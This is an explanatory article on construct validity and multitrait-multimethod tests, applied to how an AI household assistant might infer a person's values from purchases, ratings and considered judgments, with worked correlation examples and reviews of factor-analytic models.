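# Construct Validity and Multitrait–Multimethod Tests of Inferred Human Values

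## What is an inferred human value, and what would make the estimate valid?

An inferred human value is an estimate of how much a person cares about something, which a researcher or computer system derives from data about them. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading such an estimate as a measure of an attribute that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of personality and ability. Like those psychologists, economists who estimate preferences from purchases and developers of AI systems that learn what people want from their behavior have no record of the true value to check their estimates against.

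Suppose a household assistant, an AI system that orders goods for a family, uses two years of purchases to estimate how much the householder cares about privacy, saving money and the environment. She bought a doorbell camera that stores video at home, although a model that sends video to the maker's servers cost less. This suggests she cares about privacy, unless the camera was the only one in stock. Her purchase of a refurbished laptop could point to thrift or to concern for the environment. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, describe the same ambiguity with solar panels, which a person may install for sustainability, for economy, for both or for neither.

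Liscio and colleagues treat values as standards by which people justify their opinions and actions. They follow the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something includes giving it weight in decisions. On this account, a householder who values privacy treats a purchase's effect on her privacy as a reason for or against buying. Her value should therefore show in the reasons she gives as well as in what she buys.

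### Four families of method

The assistant already has a record of the householder's **choices**, which shows what she did when certain options were on sale at certain prices, given what she knew at the time. Economists call preferences derived from such choices revealed preferences. They also stage choices, for instance by asking a person to accept or decline an offer at each price on a rising list.

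The assistant could ask her. **Stated ratings and rankings** come from questions such as "How important is privacy to you, from 1 to 7?" or from asking her to rank three values. Psychologists have standard questionnaires for this, such as the Portrait Value Questionnaire. Each answer is the householder's report about herself, on one occasion and in response to one wording. As Liscio and colleagues note, critics find value questionnaires incomplete and insensitive to context. For example, someone may guard her privacy at the doctor's but hardly think about it in a supermarket.

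**Considered judgments** are what a person endorses after reviewing her reasons, new information or her earlier inconsistent answers. They take longer to collect. Suppose the householder bought the private camera but also signed up for a loyalty card whose operator sells her data. The assistant points out the tension, explains what the operator does with the data and asks which decision she stands by. Her reply is a considered judgment, and it may match neither her purchases nor her first rating.

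**Bodily and affective measures**, such as sweating, heart rate or a momentary feeling, record a reaction, which needs as much interpretation as a purchase does. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Similarly, if the householder's palms sweat at news of a data leak, she may care about privacy or fear for her bank account.

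### From choices to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way of turning choices into value estimates. A reward function gives each outcome a score. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well; the inverse problem starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Since people do not always take the option they like best, a common version assumes that they choose noisily:

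P(a) ∝ exp(βR(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, R(a) is the reward of that option, and β says how consistently she goes for higher reward. At β = 0 she picks at random. As β grows, she takes the best option almost every time. With only two options, a and b, the rule becomes

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(a) − R(b)]))

This formula multiplies the difference in reward by β, so the predicted choice rate depends only on their product. Suppose the householder picks the home-storage model in 88% of comparable purchases. A reward gap of 1 with β = 2 predicts this, because 1/(1 + exp(−2)) is about 0.88. A gap of 2 with β = 1 predicts the same 88%. An observer therefore can't tell from these purchases whether the householder is a careful shopper with a mild concern for privacy or a careless shopper who cares twice as much.

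Rescaling a reward function keeps the order of preferences the same, so Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, regard this freedom as unproblematic. But the assistant also needs to estimate how much the householder cares. If β is the same in all her purchases, a privacy gap twice as large as a money gap remains twice as large under any rescaling. But β can differ from one setting to another. Suppose she refuses tracking on 62% of the websites she visits. If β is 2 there, as it is for cameras, the reward gap is about 0.25, a quarter of the gap of 1 for cameras. If she clicks through most of the notices without reading them, β might be 0.5, and the gap is then about 1, the same as for cameras.

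The rule also treats every mistake as random, but people make systematic errors, which bias the inference. Someone who always buys the first product in the search results will seem to like those products.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the difficulty extends well beyond scale. They describe a person by two unknowns, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns what she wants into what she does, and it includes all her biases and lapses. An explanation fits if p(R) = π, where π is her policy, meaning what she does in every situation. For any reward function, some planner makes the equation true, because a planner can ignore R and output π regardless. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows π perfectly, so a longer purchase record would not help.

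One rival explanation reverses the sign of the reward. If reward R and planner p produce the householder's purchases, then −R and a planner that pursues the opposite of its goal produce them too. A woman who values privacy and shops competently buys the same camera as a woman who detests privacy and always chooses the opposite of what she wants. The second explanation is absurd, but the purchases alone can't rule it out.

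A preference for simple explanations does not settle which explanation is right either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function, and reversing the signs of both adds very little to the program. Some degenerate explanations, such as that the person wants nothing and merely acts as she does, are about as short as any explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with qualitative support, that the explanation a sensible human would give is longer than these. The reversed-sign result does not depend on that conjecture.

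Opposite motives can plausibly explain the same act. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. Most observers could tell which motive she had by watching her on other occasions, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that these observers already hold many assumptions about people.

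They call such premises normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational, that do not come from observation alone. Questionnaire answers are also useful evidence, but the theorem still applies because answering is behaviour too. The householder could misreport her values as consistently as she shops against them. Asking her helps only if we assume that her answers bear some relation to her values and do not share all the errors of her shopping. This assumption is much weaker than assuming that she shops rationally, and researchers can test parts of it.

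In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the resulting purchases that people like the products. Purchases alone give no sign that this conclusion might be wrong. If the householder also rates the product poorly and, on reflection, wishes she had not bought it, the conflict at least shows that one of the assistant's readings is wrong. Liscio and colleagues cite the problem of inferring preferences and rationality together as a reason to collect written motivations alongside choices. Their methods prioritize the motivations when the two conflict, which is itself a normative assumption.

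### Reliability and two kinds of validity

How much the householder cares about privacy is what psychologists call a construct, an attribute they postulate to explain what people do on tests and elsewhere. Three more terms describe how well a score captures a construct.

Reliability is the share of variation in a score that is not random error. The assistant's developers could estimate it by computing privacy scores for several hundred households from purchases in odd-numbered weeks, computing them again from even-numbered weeks, and correlating the two sets. A high correlation would show that the score is repeatable, but not that it measures how much a household values privacy. If privacy-protecting cameras cost more, the score may instead reflect income, which is also stable from week to week.

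Convergent validity is agreement between different methods that are meant to measure the same trait. The developers would find it if households with high privacy scores from purchases also tended to rank privacy highly in a questionnaire. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, place reliability and validity on one continuum, where reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between methods as different as possible. Comparing odd and even weeks of shopping is near the reliability end, while comparing purchases with a questionnaire is well towards the validity end.

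Discriminant validity is separation between measures of different traits. If the privacy score rises and falls with a score for free spending, it may not measure anything specific to privacy. Campbell and Fiske stress that a test can fail by correlating too highly with tests it should differ from. Their matrix shows the correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods, so researchers can check convergence and separation together.

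### Meaning from a network of predictions

Before 1955, testers usually validated a test by correlating it with a criterion, an outcome they already accepted as the thing of interest. An employer, for example, can check a block-handling test against later job performance. Cronbach and Meehl addressed cases where no criterion is good enough and where checking each criterion against a better one would never end. They proposed that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to observations and to other constructs. Together, these laws form what they call a nomological network. To validate a test, testers derive predictions from the network and check whether they hold.

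The sweating palms example continues with made-up figures. The test correlates .50 with sweating, .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class and vocational aim are negligible, which counts against the idea that it measures academic ambition. The case that the test measures anxiety rests on the whole pattern of correlations, including the negligible ones.

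A network for privacy might predict that high scorers refuse loyalty cards even at a discount, rank privacy above convenience and choose the private camera when both models cost the same. It might also predict that scores have little to do with income once prices are equal, and that one advertisement does not change them much. Cronbach and Meehl observe that if a passing influence changes scores widely, this limits how far a score can reflect a person's typical behaviour.

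The first measure of something need not remain the standard for judging later ones. People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust thermometers partly because the readings agreed with touch. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, and physicists found a theory to explain them, so nobody now uses touch to correct a thermometer. Similarly, the study of someone's values could start with their purchases without continuing to judge every other method against them.

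The approach has drawbacks. When two tests of one construct disagree, the correlation does not show whether the problem is in one of the tests or in the idea of the construct. People must also accept roughly the same network before they can share a validation. If one researcher takes privacy to mean keeping data from companies and another takes it to mean keeping neighbours from looking in, evidence that convinces one may not convince the other.

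Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to state the degree of a test's construct validity, which they thought would usually be a range. Suppose creativity is defined as unrelated to knowledge. If a supposed creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, at least 16% (.40 squared) of its reliable variation concerns something other than creativity. If it also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, at least 36% is tentatively relevant to creativity. The relevant share would then lie between 36% and 84%. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack says few researchers do this kind of work and concludes that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown.

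### Validity for an interpretation and a use

Later theorists moved away from treating validity as a property of the instrument. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) argues that validity belongs to the meaning of scores and the actions people base on them, because a score depends on the respondents and the setting as well as the questions. Messick uses "score" for any summary of consistent behaviour, so his principles cover a number that an assistant computes from receipts. A rival definition keeps validity as a property of the test.

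He names two main threats, and one score can suffer from both. Construct underrepresentation means that a measure is too narrow. For example, purchases don't measure forms of privacy that no shop sells, such as what the householder tells her relatives. Construct-irrelevant variance means that a measure picks up something else, such as income or what the local shop stocks.

*An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) treats an interpretation as an argument that leads from scores to statements or actions, and validation as a judgment of how plausible that argument is. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) adds that more ambitious claims need more support. The assistant needs little beyond a good record of predicting the householder's purchases to say that she will probably choose the home-storage camera again, but it needs the kind of evidence Cronbach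 and Meehl described to say that she cares more about privacy than about saving money.

Kane holds that validating an interpretation of a score does not validate a use that rests on it. If the assistant uses the score to turn down every discount that requires her data, the consequences need their own assessment. The assistant might be right about her priorities and still harm her by refusing a discount in a month when she cannot pay the rent. That harm would be a reason to stop the practice, but not by itself a reason to think the estimate is wrong.

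## What does a multitrait–multimethod matrix test?

The multitrait–multimethod matrix, a table of correlations proposed by Campbell and Fiske, tests whether people's scores depend more on the trait or on the method. A single correlation can't show which. If people who rate privacy highly on a questionnaire also rate the environment highly, the two values may go together, or some people may give high ratings to everything.

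Campbell and Fiske therefore treat every test as a trait-method unit, a combination of the content being measured and a procedure that could also measure other content. They cite the psychologist E. L. Thorndike, who found in 1920 that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated .63. He thought this unreasonably high and blamed a halo effect, in which a general impression of a person influences every rating. But he had only common sense to judge how high the correlation should be. Researchers need at least two traits and two methods to demonstrate a method effect without such a guess.

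### The blocks and the four criteria

Measuring three traits with three methods gives nine scores per person. Campbell and Fiske sort the correlations among these scores into blocks. A monomethod block holds the correlations among scores from one method, along with the reliability of each score. A heteromethod block holds the correlations between scores from two methods. Its diagonal, called the validity diagonal, contains the correlations between measures of the same trait. The other correlations in the block are between scores that share neither trait nor method.

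They then apply four criteria:

1. Each value on the validity diagonal should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to make further study worthwhile.
2. It should be higher than the values in its row and column of the heteromethod block, which link scores with neither trait nor method in common.
3. It should be higher than the correlations between either of its two scores and other traits measured by the same method.
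4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern in every block.

The first criterion concerns convergent validity and the other three concern discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske admit that the second may seem too obvious to state, but they report that published measures often fail it. They expect most measures to fail the third. Even in their invented example matrix, only the scores from one of the three methods come close to meeting it.

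### A matrix for privacy, saving and the environment

Suppose the developers of the household assistant use choices, rankings and considered judgments to score several hundred householders on how much they care about privacy, saving and the environment. Each householder ranks twenty values, because if they ranked only these three, placing one higher would push the others down, and that alone would make the correlations between their ranks negative.

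Each score has three parts:

score = 0.6 × trait + 0.5 × method + noise

The trait part reflects how much the person cares about the value. The method part is whatever moves all her scores from one method up or down together. For example, a shopper's choices may show clear preferences about data, price and packaging if she is attentive, and weak preferences about all three if she is careless. In an interview about her considered judgments, a wish to please the interviewer could also shift all her scores together.

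Let each trait and each method have a variance of 1, and let the noise have a variance of 0.39. The variance of a score is then 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.39 = 1, so the correlation between two scores equals their covariance. The traits correlate at 0.2 with each other, while the methods are independent of one another and of the traits. This gives three kinds of correlation:

- same trait, different methods: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
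- different traits, same method: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.32
- different traits, different methods: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.07

The reliability of each score is 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61, because both the trait part and the method part recur when the developers repeat the same measurement. In the full matrix, reliabilities are in parentheses and the validity diagonals in bold. P, S and E stand for privacy, saving and the environment.

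| | Choices P | Choices S | Choices E | Rankings P | Rankings S | Rankings E | Judgments P | Judgments S | Judgments E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices P | (.61) | | | | | | | | |
| Choices S | .32 | (.61) | | | | | | | |
| Choices E | .32 | .32 | (.61) | | | | | | |
| Rankings P | **.36** | .07 | .07 | (.61) | | | | | |
| Rankings S | .07 | **.36** | .07 | .32 | (.61) | | | | |
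| Rankings E | .07 | .07 | **.36** | .32 | .32 | (.61) | | | |
| Judgments P | **.36** | .07 | .07 | **.36** | .07 | .07 | (.61) | | |
| Judgments S | .07 | **.36** | .07 | .07 | **.36** | .07 | .32 | (.61) | |
| Judgments E | .07 | .07 | **.36** | .07 | .07 | **.36** | .32 | .32 | (.61) |

The two methods for measuring privacy correlate at .36, well above zero, so they have something in common. Comparing that correlation with .07 shows that most of what they share is specific to privacy. If the methods agreed only because some householders score high on everything, a privacy score from choices would correlate just as well with a saving score from rankings.

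Householders' privacy scores from choices correlate slightly more strongly with their privacy scores from rankings (.36), which share the trait, than with their saving scores from choices (.32), which share the method. The shared method adds .25 to the correlation, which is the difference between .32 and .07 and the square of the method loading.

If the method loading rises to 0.6 and only the noise shrinks to keep the variance at 1, the correlation between different traits measured by the same method becomes 0.072 + 0.36 = 0.43. This is higher than the correlation between two measures of privacy, which is still .36, so the matrix fails the third criterion. Developers who checked only convergence would miss the problem, and those who checked only reliability would think their scores had improved, because reliability rises from .61 to .72. The scores contain as much information about the traits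 as before, since the gap between .36 and .07 is unchanged, but the method now accounts for as much of the variation as the trait does.

With these traits, the matrix passes if the method loading is below about 0.54, and at 0.5 it passes by only .04. In a sample of 200 householders, chance typically moves a correlation of .36 up or down by about .06, so a real study of that size could easily get the wrong result. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, count the lack of formal significance tests among the main weaknesses of the original method. They turn each criterion into a statistical hypothesis and test it on correlations from a model that removes measurement error.

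The example can't test the fourth criterion, because all pairs of traits correlate equally, so there is no pattern to reproduce. Suppose instead that privacy correlates −0.3 with saving and 0.3 with the environment, while saving and the environment are unrelated. Within one method, these three correlations become .14, .36 and .25, in that order. Across methods, they become −.11, .11 and 0. The levels differ, but the pairs rank in the same order in both sets, so the criterion is met.

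Real methods are rarely as independent as these. If the method parts correlated at 0.4, every correlation across methods would rise by .10, and the .36 and .07 would become .46 and .17. The higher agreement would not be further evidence that the methods measure privacy, and the gap between the two figures would stay the same. Campbell and Fiske think researchers can usually hope only for evidence of relative validity, meaning agreement specific to a trait beyond what the methods share.

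### What Campbell and Fiske found in published data

Campbell and Fiske found few complete matrices in the literature, and most of those gave a "rather sorry picture", in their words. In a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test for the same traits. The peer ratings of different traits correlated between .63 and .78, but the two measures of the same trait correlated only between .10 and .16. A child's peer rating for honesty therefore predicted the child's peer rating for courtesy well, but barely predicted the child's honesty score on the word-association test.

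Measures of behaviour had the same problem. Anderson's 1937 study measured hunger and thirst in rats with an activity wheel and with an obstruction box. In the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated .87, about as highly as each measure correlated with itself when repeated. Hunger in the wheel correlated only .48 with hunger in the box. Studying choices instead of questionnaire answers may therefore not avoid method variance.

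Another of their examples shows how a single method can seem to confirm a theory. Burwen and Campbell measured attitudes towards fathers, bosses and peers by interview and by a checklist of traits. In the interviews, attitudes towards father and boss correlated .64, which taken alone would suggest a general attitude towards authority. But the interview and checklist measures of attitude towards the boss correlated −.10, so there was no evidence that either measured that attitude.

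The best results came from an assessment of 124 trainee clinical psychologists on 22 traits. The ratings came from the trainees themselves, from three teammates who had lived with each trainee for six days, and from the assessment staff. Self-ratings and teammates' ratings of assertiveness correlated .46, higher than all but one of the comparison values across those two methods. By a rough test, 13 of the 22 traits clearly met the second criterion for every pair of methods. The data also did well on the fourth criterion, since the correlations among traits in the self-ratings resembled those in the teammates' ratings, with a correlation of .84 between the two sets. Staff had seen the other ratings before giving their own, so the fairest comparison is between self-ratings and teammates' ratings. In that comparison, agreement on "unshakable poise" was only .14.

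Sometimes a matrix can't distinguish between two explanations for its correlations. In a study of mechanical and electrical knowledge, each tested with verbal and with pictorial questions, scores that shared neither subject nor question type still correlated at .45 and .49. One explanation is that people who know about machines may also know about circuits. The other is that the tests all used multiple-choice questions and the same answer sheets, so people who are good at taking such tests could do well on all of them. Campbell and Fiske conclude that deciding between these explanations would require methods and traits that differ more from each other.

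For the same reason, they advise researchers to include at least two traits they expect to be unrelated. They also note that two clearly different methods are enough for a minimal demonstration of convergence, but no study can show that a measure is distinct from every other trait. For example, the developers might show that their privacy score is distinct from their scores for saving and the environment, yet the privacy score might still mostly reflect distrust of large companies.

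The choice of people also affects the correlations. If nobody who cares strongly about privacy buys a household assistant, the developers' sample covers a narrow range of concern for privacy but perhaps the full range of concern for saving. This lowers only the correlations that involve privacy, so the privacy measures look worse than they are. Campbell and Fiske consider this uneven restriction a greater hazard than a narrow range on all traits.

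Two methods of measuring a trait may fail to agree at all for several reasons. Both methods may be inadequate, or one may measure something other than the trait. The trait may also not be a single thing, so that people's responses on each test depend on features specific to that test.

### Correcting for unreliability

Noise lowers correlations and can distort comparisons between them. Suppose the developers get each considered judgment from one hurried question, which halves the trait and method loadings for that method to 0.3 and 0.25. Privacy from choices now correlates 0.6 × 0.3 = .18 with privacy from judgments, which is below the .32 correlation between different values measured from choices. The matrix fails the third criterion, although the ratio of trait to method loadings in the judgments hasn't changed.

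A formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904 estimates what the correlation would be without random error. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, gives it as

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

The reliability of the hurried judgments is .09 + .0625 = .1525, so the corrected value is .18 / √(.61 × .1525) = .59. The .32 within choices becomes .32 / .61 = .53, and the matrix passes again. The corrected value is still far from 1, although both methods measure the same trait, because the correction removes noise but not method variance, which is repeatable.

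The formula is also unstable when measures are noisy. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, examined tasks that measure how well people suppress a distracting response, such as naming a word's ink colour when the word spells another colour. Across 24 such tasks, the noise from one trial to the next was about eight times as large as the true differences between people. When they simulated two such tasks with a true correlation of 0.80, the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% exceeded 1, the maximum possible for a correlation.

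Schumacker attributes corrected values above 1 to errors that are not randomly distributed and recommends reporting them as 1.0. But the simulated data matched the formula's assumptions well, so ordinary sampling variation can also produce such values. Reporting 1.0 would then present a very uncertain estimate as perfect agreement. Schumacker also repeats an earlier review's claim that the correction shows whether a correlation is low because of error or because the two measures are unrelated. The simulation suggests that it can do so only if the reliabilities are high enough to keep the corrected value stable.

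Recruiting more people does not remove the bias. As Rouder and colleagues explain, the number of participants determines how much a correlation varies by chance, while the number of trials per person determines how much noise lowers it. A company with a million customers and three relevant purchases from each would get a very precise estimate of the correlation, but the estimate would be much too low.

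The result also depends on which reliability goes into the formula. Johnson (1950) objected to reliabilities based on two halves of a test or on two equivalent forms. Slight differences in content between the halves or forms lower the reliability but not the correlation with another test, so the corrected correlation is too high. Suppose the developers compare purchases of cameras with purchases of phones and get a reliability of .45 instead of .61 for each method. They would correct the correlation of .36 to .80 instead of .59.

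Finally, the formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. Spearman (1910) defended such assumptions as legitimate in many cases, such as the measurement of physical objects, though he conceded that errors there are usually tiny. People are harder to measure twice because they can change their minds. If someone reads about a data leak between two interviews, her answers may change as a result, and the formula would count that change as error. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error and its estimation*, also model errors shared by two measurements, such as a mistake in preparing a blood sample that affects every substance measured in it. A positive shared error can raise a correlation, and dividing by the reliabilities then raises it further.

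### Agreement across people and agreement across options

The correlations in the matrix describe differences between people, such as who scores above average on privacy. But an assistant that shops for one householder has to predict whether she would prefer the more private camera or the one that uses less electricity. To do that, its reward function has to give the right differences between options for the same person.

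Agreement of the first kind does not guarantee the second. Suppose three householders receive these scores out of ten:

| Householder | Choices: privacy | Choices: saving | Choices: environment | Judgments: privacy | Judgments: saving | Judgments: environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 9 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

For each value, the two methods correlate perfectly across the householders. Both give C the highest privacy score and B the highest environment score. Yet for every householder, the choices rank privacy first and the environment last, while the judgments reverse that order. This could happen if everyone gave the interviewer greener answers than their shopping would suggest. Computing a correlation subtracts each score's average across people, which removes any bias that affects everyone equally. In a reward function,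 such a bias remains and can reverse every decision.

Conversely, two methods can agree about what each person wants more even when their scores hardly correlate across people. Suppose both methods find that every householder values a working smoke alarm far above a scented candle. Their scores for the smoke alarm may still hardly correlate, because householders differ so little in how much they value it. *The reliability paradox* describes the same problem in psychological experiments, where tasks that produce a robust effect often fail to produce reliable differences between individuals. A low correlation across people is therefore weak evidence against a reward function for one person.

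The developers could test agreement across options by having two methods score the same forty products for one householder and correlating the scores across products. Any correction for unreliability would then need a reliability calculated across products too. Schumacker makes the corresponding distinction for tests, between the reliability of person scores and the reliability of item scores. Pooling all householders and products into one correlation would mix the two kinds of agreement, and a high correlation might come mostly from differences between people.

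### Agreement in order and agreement in amount

Two methods can give scores that correlate perfectly across options but differ in size. Suppose the householder's choices imply that she would pay 5 dollars extra for a camera that stores video at home, 2 dollars for a lens cover and 1 dollar to avoid creating an account. Her considered judgments imply 50, 20 and 10 dollars for the same features. The correlation is exactly 1, because multiplying every score by ten does not change it. If the home-storage camera costs 20 dollars more than the alternative, an assistant that relies on her judgments will buy it, while one that relies on her choices will buy the cheaper camera.

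A rank correlation is even less demanding because it uses only the order. Prices of 50, 49 and 1 dollars would correlate perfectly in rank with 5, 2 and 1, even though at 49 dollars the lens cover is worth almost as much as home storage.

The tenfold gap changes the trade-off between money and privacy, because the value of a dollar stays fixed while the value of privacy grows. It is therefore not a harmless rescaling of the whole reward function. Marsh and colleagues list agreement in average level across methods among the criteria that later researchers added to the original ones. Comparing averages would expose the gap between 5 and 50 dollars if it were typical of householders. But the averages can match even when the two methods disagree about individuals. For example, if choices put three people's price for home storage at 20, 25 and 30 dollars and judgments put it at 5, 25 and 45, the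 average is 25 dollars by both methods and the correlation is still 1. To find out whether the assistant would pay the right price for a particular householder, the developers have to compare the two dollar figures for her.

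## How can trait and method be separated when the true value is unknown?

The Campbell–Fiske criteria show whether trait or method matters more to people's scores, but not how much each contributes. With three methods, researchers can calculate the trait's contribution from the correlations alone if the methods' errors are unrelated. Factor models extend the calculation to several traits.

### The three-method identity

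Suppose three methods measure one trait. Each score is then

x₁ = λ₁T + e₁
x₂ = λ₂T + e₂
x₃ = λ₃T + e₃

Here T is the trait, and λ, the loading, says how strongly a method's scores depend on it. The error e contains everything else, including method effects as well as noise. Let the trait and all three scores have a variance of 1. If the errors are unrelated to the trait and to one another, two scores can correlate only because both depend on the trait, so

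r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂
r₁₃ = λ₁λ₃
r₂₃ = λ₂λ₃

Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third cancels λ₂ and λ₃:

r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃ = λ₁²

The squared loading is the share of the variance in the first method's scores that comes from the trait. Suppose the developers of the household assistant measure concern for privacy by choices, rankings and considered judgments, and the true loadings are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The developers can observe only the correlations, which are .48 between choices and rankings, .40 between choices and judgments, and .30 between rankings and judgments. For choices, .48 × .40 / .30 = .64, which is 0.8 squared. The same calculation gives .36 for rankings and .25 for judgments.

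The trait therefore accounts for 64% of the variance in the choice scores. The other 36% is method effects and noise, which the developers can separate if they know the scores' reliability. If the reliability is .80, 20% of the variance is noise and the remaining 16% is repeatable but specific to choices.

Two methods are not enough because they give one correlation for two unknown loadings. A correlation of 0.48 fits loadings of 0.8 and 0.6, but it also fits 0.96 and 0.5, or 0.69 and 0.69. A third method adds one unknown and two correlations, which makes three equations for three unknowns.

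That leaves no spare correlation for checking the assumption that the errors are unrelated, on which the whole result depends. If two methods share an error, the formula still gives a figure, but it is usually wrong and occasionally impossible. For example, correlations of .60, .60 and .30 would imply that the trait accounts for 120% of the variance. A fourth method allows a partial check, since r₁₂ × r₃₄, r₁₃ × r₂₄ and r₁₄ × r₂₃ should all be equal if the errors are unrelated.

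The estimate is also subject to sampling error in all three correlations. In a sample of 200 householders, the .30 could easily have been .24 or .36. Even if the other two correlations were exactly right, the estimate for choices would then be .80 or .53 instead of .64.

### Adding more traits

Measuring several traits lets researchers estimate the method's contribution too. In the matrix for privacy, saving and the environment, any two methods correlated at .36 when they measured the same trait. The identity gives .36 × .36 / .36 = .36 as the trait's share of each score. Scores that shared neither trait nor method correlated at .07. This is .36 times the correlation between traits, so the traits correlate at about 0.2. Sharing a method raised the correlation between different traits by .25, which is the method's share of each score. Noise makes up the remaining .39.

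These are the figures used to build the example, but the calculation recovers them only because the methods were unrelated. If the methods can correlate, another set of figures fits equally well:

| | Unrelated methods | Correlated methods |
|---|---|---|
| Trait's share of variance | .36 | .29 |
| Method's share of variance | .25 | .32 |
| Noise | .39 | .39 |
| Correlation between traits | .20 | 0 |
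| Correlation between methods | 0 | .22 |

Both columns reproduce every correlation in the matrix, so a larger sample would not show which one is right. In one, a householder's score depends mainly on what she cares about, while in the other it depends mainly on how the developers measured her values.

### Why the full model often fails

Confirmatory factor analysis does this kind of calculation on a whole matrix. Researchers specify which unobserved factors each score depends on, and software searches for the loadings and correlations that best reproduce the data. In the most general version, the correlated-trait, correlated-method model, each score has a trait part, a method part and an error, and traits can correlate with traits and methods with methods. In principle, researchers can use this model to estimate these correlations and the share of variance due to each part.

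Eid (2000), in *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions*, cites a proof that this model has no unique solution when all its loadings are equal, as they are in the householder example. Real loadings usually differ, but the model still often fails. The software may not find a solution, or it may return an impossible one, such as one with a negative variance.

*Estimation Problems in the Block-Diagonal Model of the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Brannick and Spector, 1990) reports estimation problems when fitting the model to 17 of 18 published matrices. *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* (Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart, 2015) reports that about 35% of attempts to fit a one-trait version to simulated data did not converge. Marsh and colleagues point out that the full model can fail even on data simulated to match it. They call it a conceptual gold standard but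 not an empirical one, and note that experts do not agree on which model to use instead.

One remedy is to keep the model but change how the software represents it. *A Reformulated Correlated Trait–Correlated Method Model for Multitrait–Multimethod Data* (Fan and Lance, 2016) reports that this produces usable solutions more often. However, rewriting the equations can't show which of two explanations is right if both predict the same correlations.

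Another remedy is the correlated-errors model, which has no method factors. Each score depends on a trait and an error, and errors can correlate if the scores come from the same method. The model estimates the trait loadings and the correlations between traits, and it usually converges. But it assumes that different methods have unrelated effects, which rules out the second column of the table above. It also doesn't separate repeatable method effects from noise, so it can make scores look less reliable than they are. In a study of sunbathing that Eid analysed, the estimated reliabilities were between .25 and .78 with the correlated-errors model and between .57 and .83 with Eid's own model.

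### Taking one method as the reference

Eid's model has one fewer method factor than there are methods. The researcher chooses one method as the reference, and the trait is the repeatable part of that method's scores. For every other method, the model divides the repeatable part of the scores into what the reference scores predict and what they don't. Eid calls the predicted share "consistency" and the rest "method specificity". The unpredicted part is what remains after the prediction, so it cannot correlate with the reference scores for the same trait.

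Suppose the developers use choices as the reference for the householders' privacy scores. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between choices and judgments from .36 to .59, which gives .35 when squared. Choices therefore predict 35% of the repeatable variation in judgments, and the other 65% is specific to judgments.

Some of this 65% may be error, such as a wish to please the interviewer, but some may be concern for kinds of privacy that shops don't sell. The trait also includes whatever distorts the choices, such as how attentively people shop. The model therefore measures how far judgments depart from choices, but it doesn't show which is closer to what people value.

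Eid demonstrated the model on ratings of 80 managers by the managers themselves, their supervisors and their subordinates. The ratings covered administrative ability, ability to give feedback and consideration for others. Eid used the self-ratings as the reference. Supervisors' and subordinates' ratings of the ability to give feedback both differed widely from the self-ratings. On the other two traits, supervisors agreed with the managers more closely than subordinates did.

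He then tried the other two groups as references. The model fit best with the self-ratings as the reference, but a standard test rejected none of the three versions (p = .30, .13 and .10). With so few managers, model fit is weak grounds for choosing a reference.

The model needs at least three traits or three methods. With two traits and two methods, it has a solution only if the researcher adds restrictions, such as setting all the loadings equal.

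### Choices, reports and bodily measures differ in kind

Eid and colleagues (2008), in *Structural equation modeling of multitrait-multimethod data*, argue that researchers should choose a model based on the study's design rather than on which model happens to fit. Geiser and colleagues explain that the main distinction is between interchangeable and structurally different methods.

If a researcher picks students at random from a class to rate a professor's teaching, the students are interchangeable, so the model can use the same loadings for all of them and treat their individual biases as unrelated. The trait is then the average rating the whole class would give, and adding more students brings the estimate closer to it.

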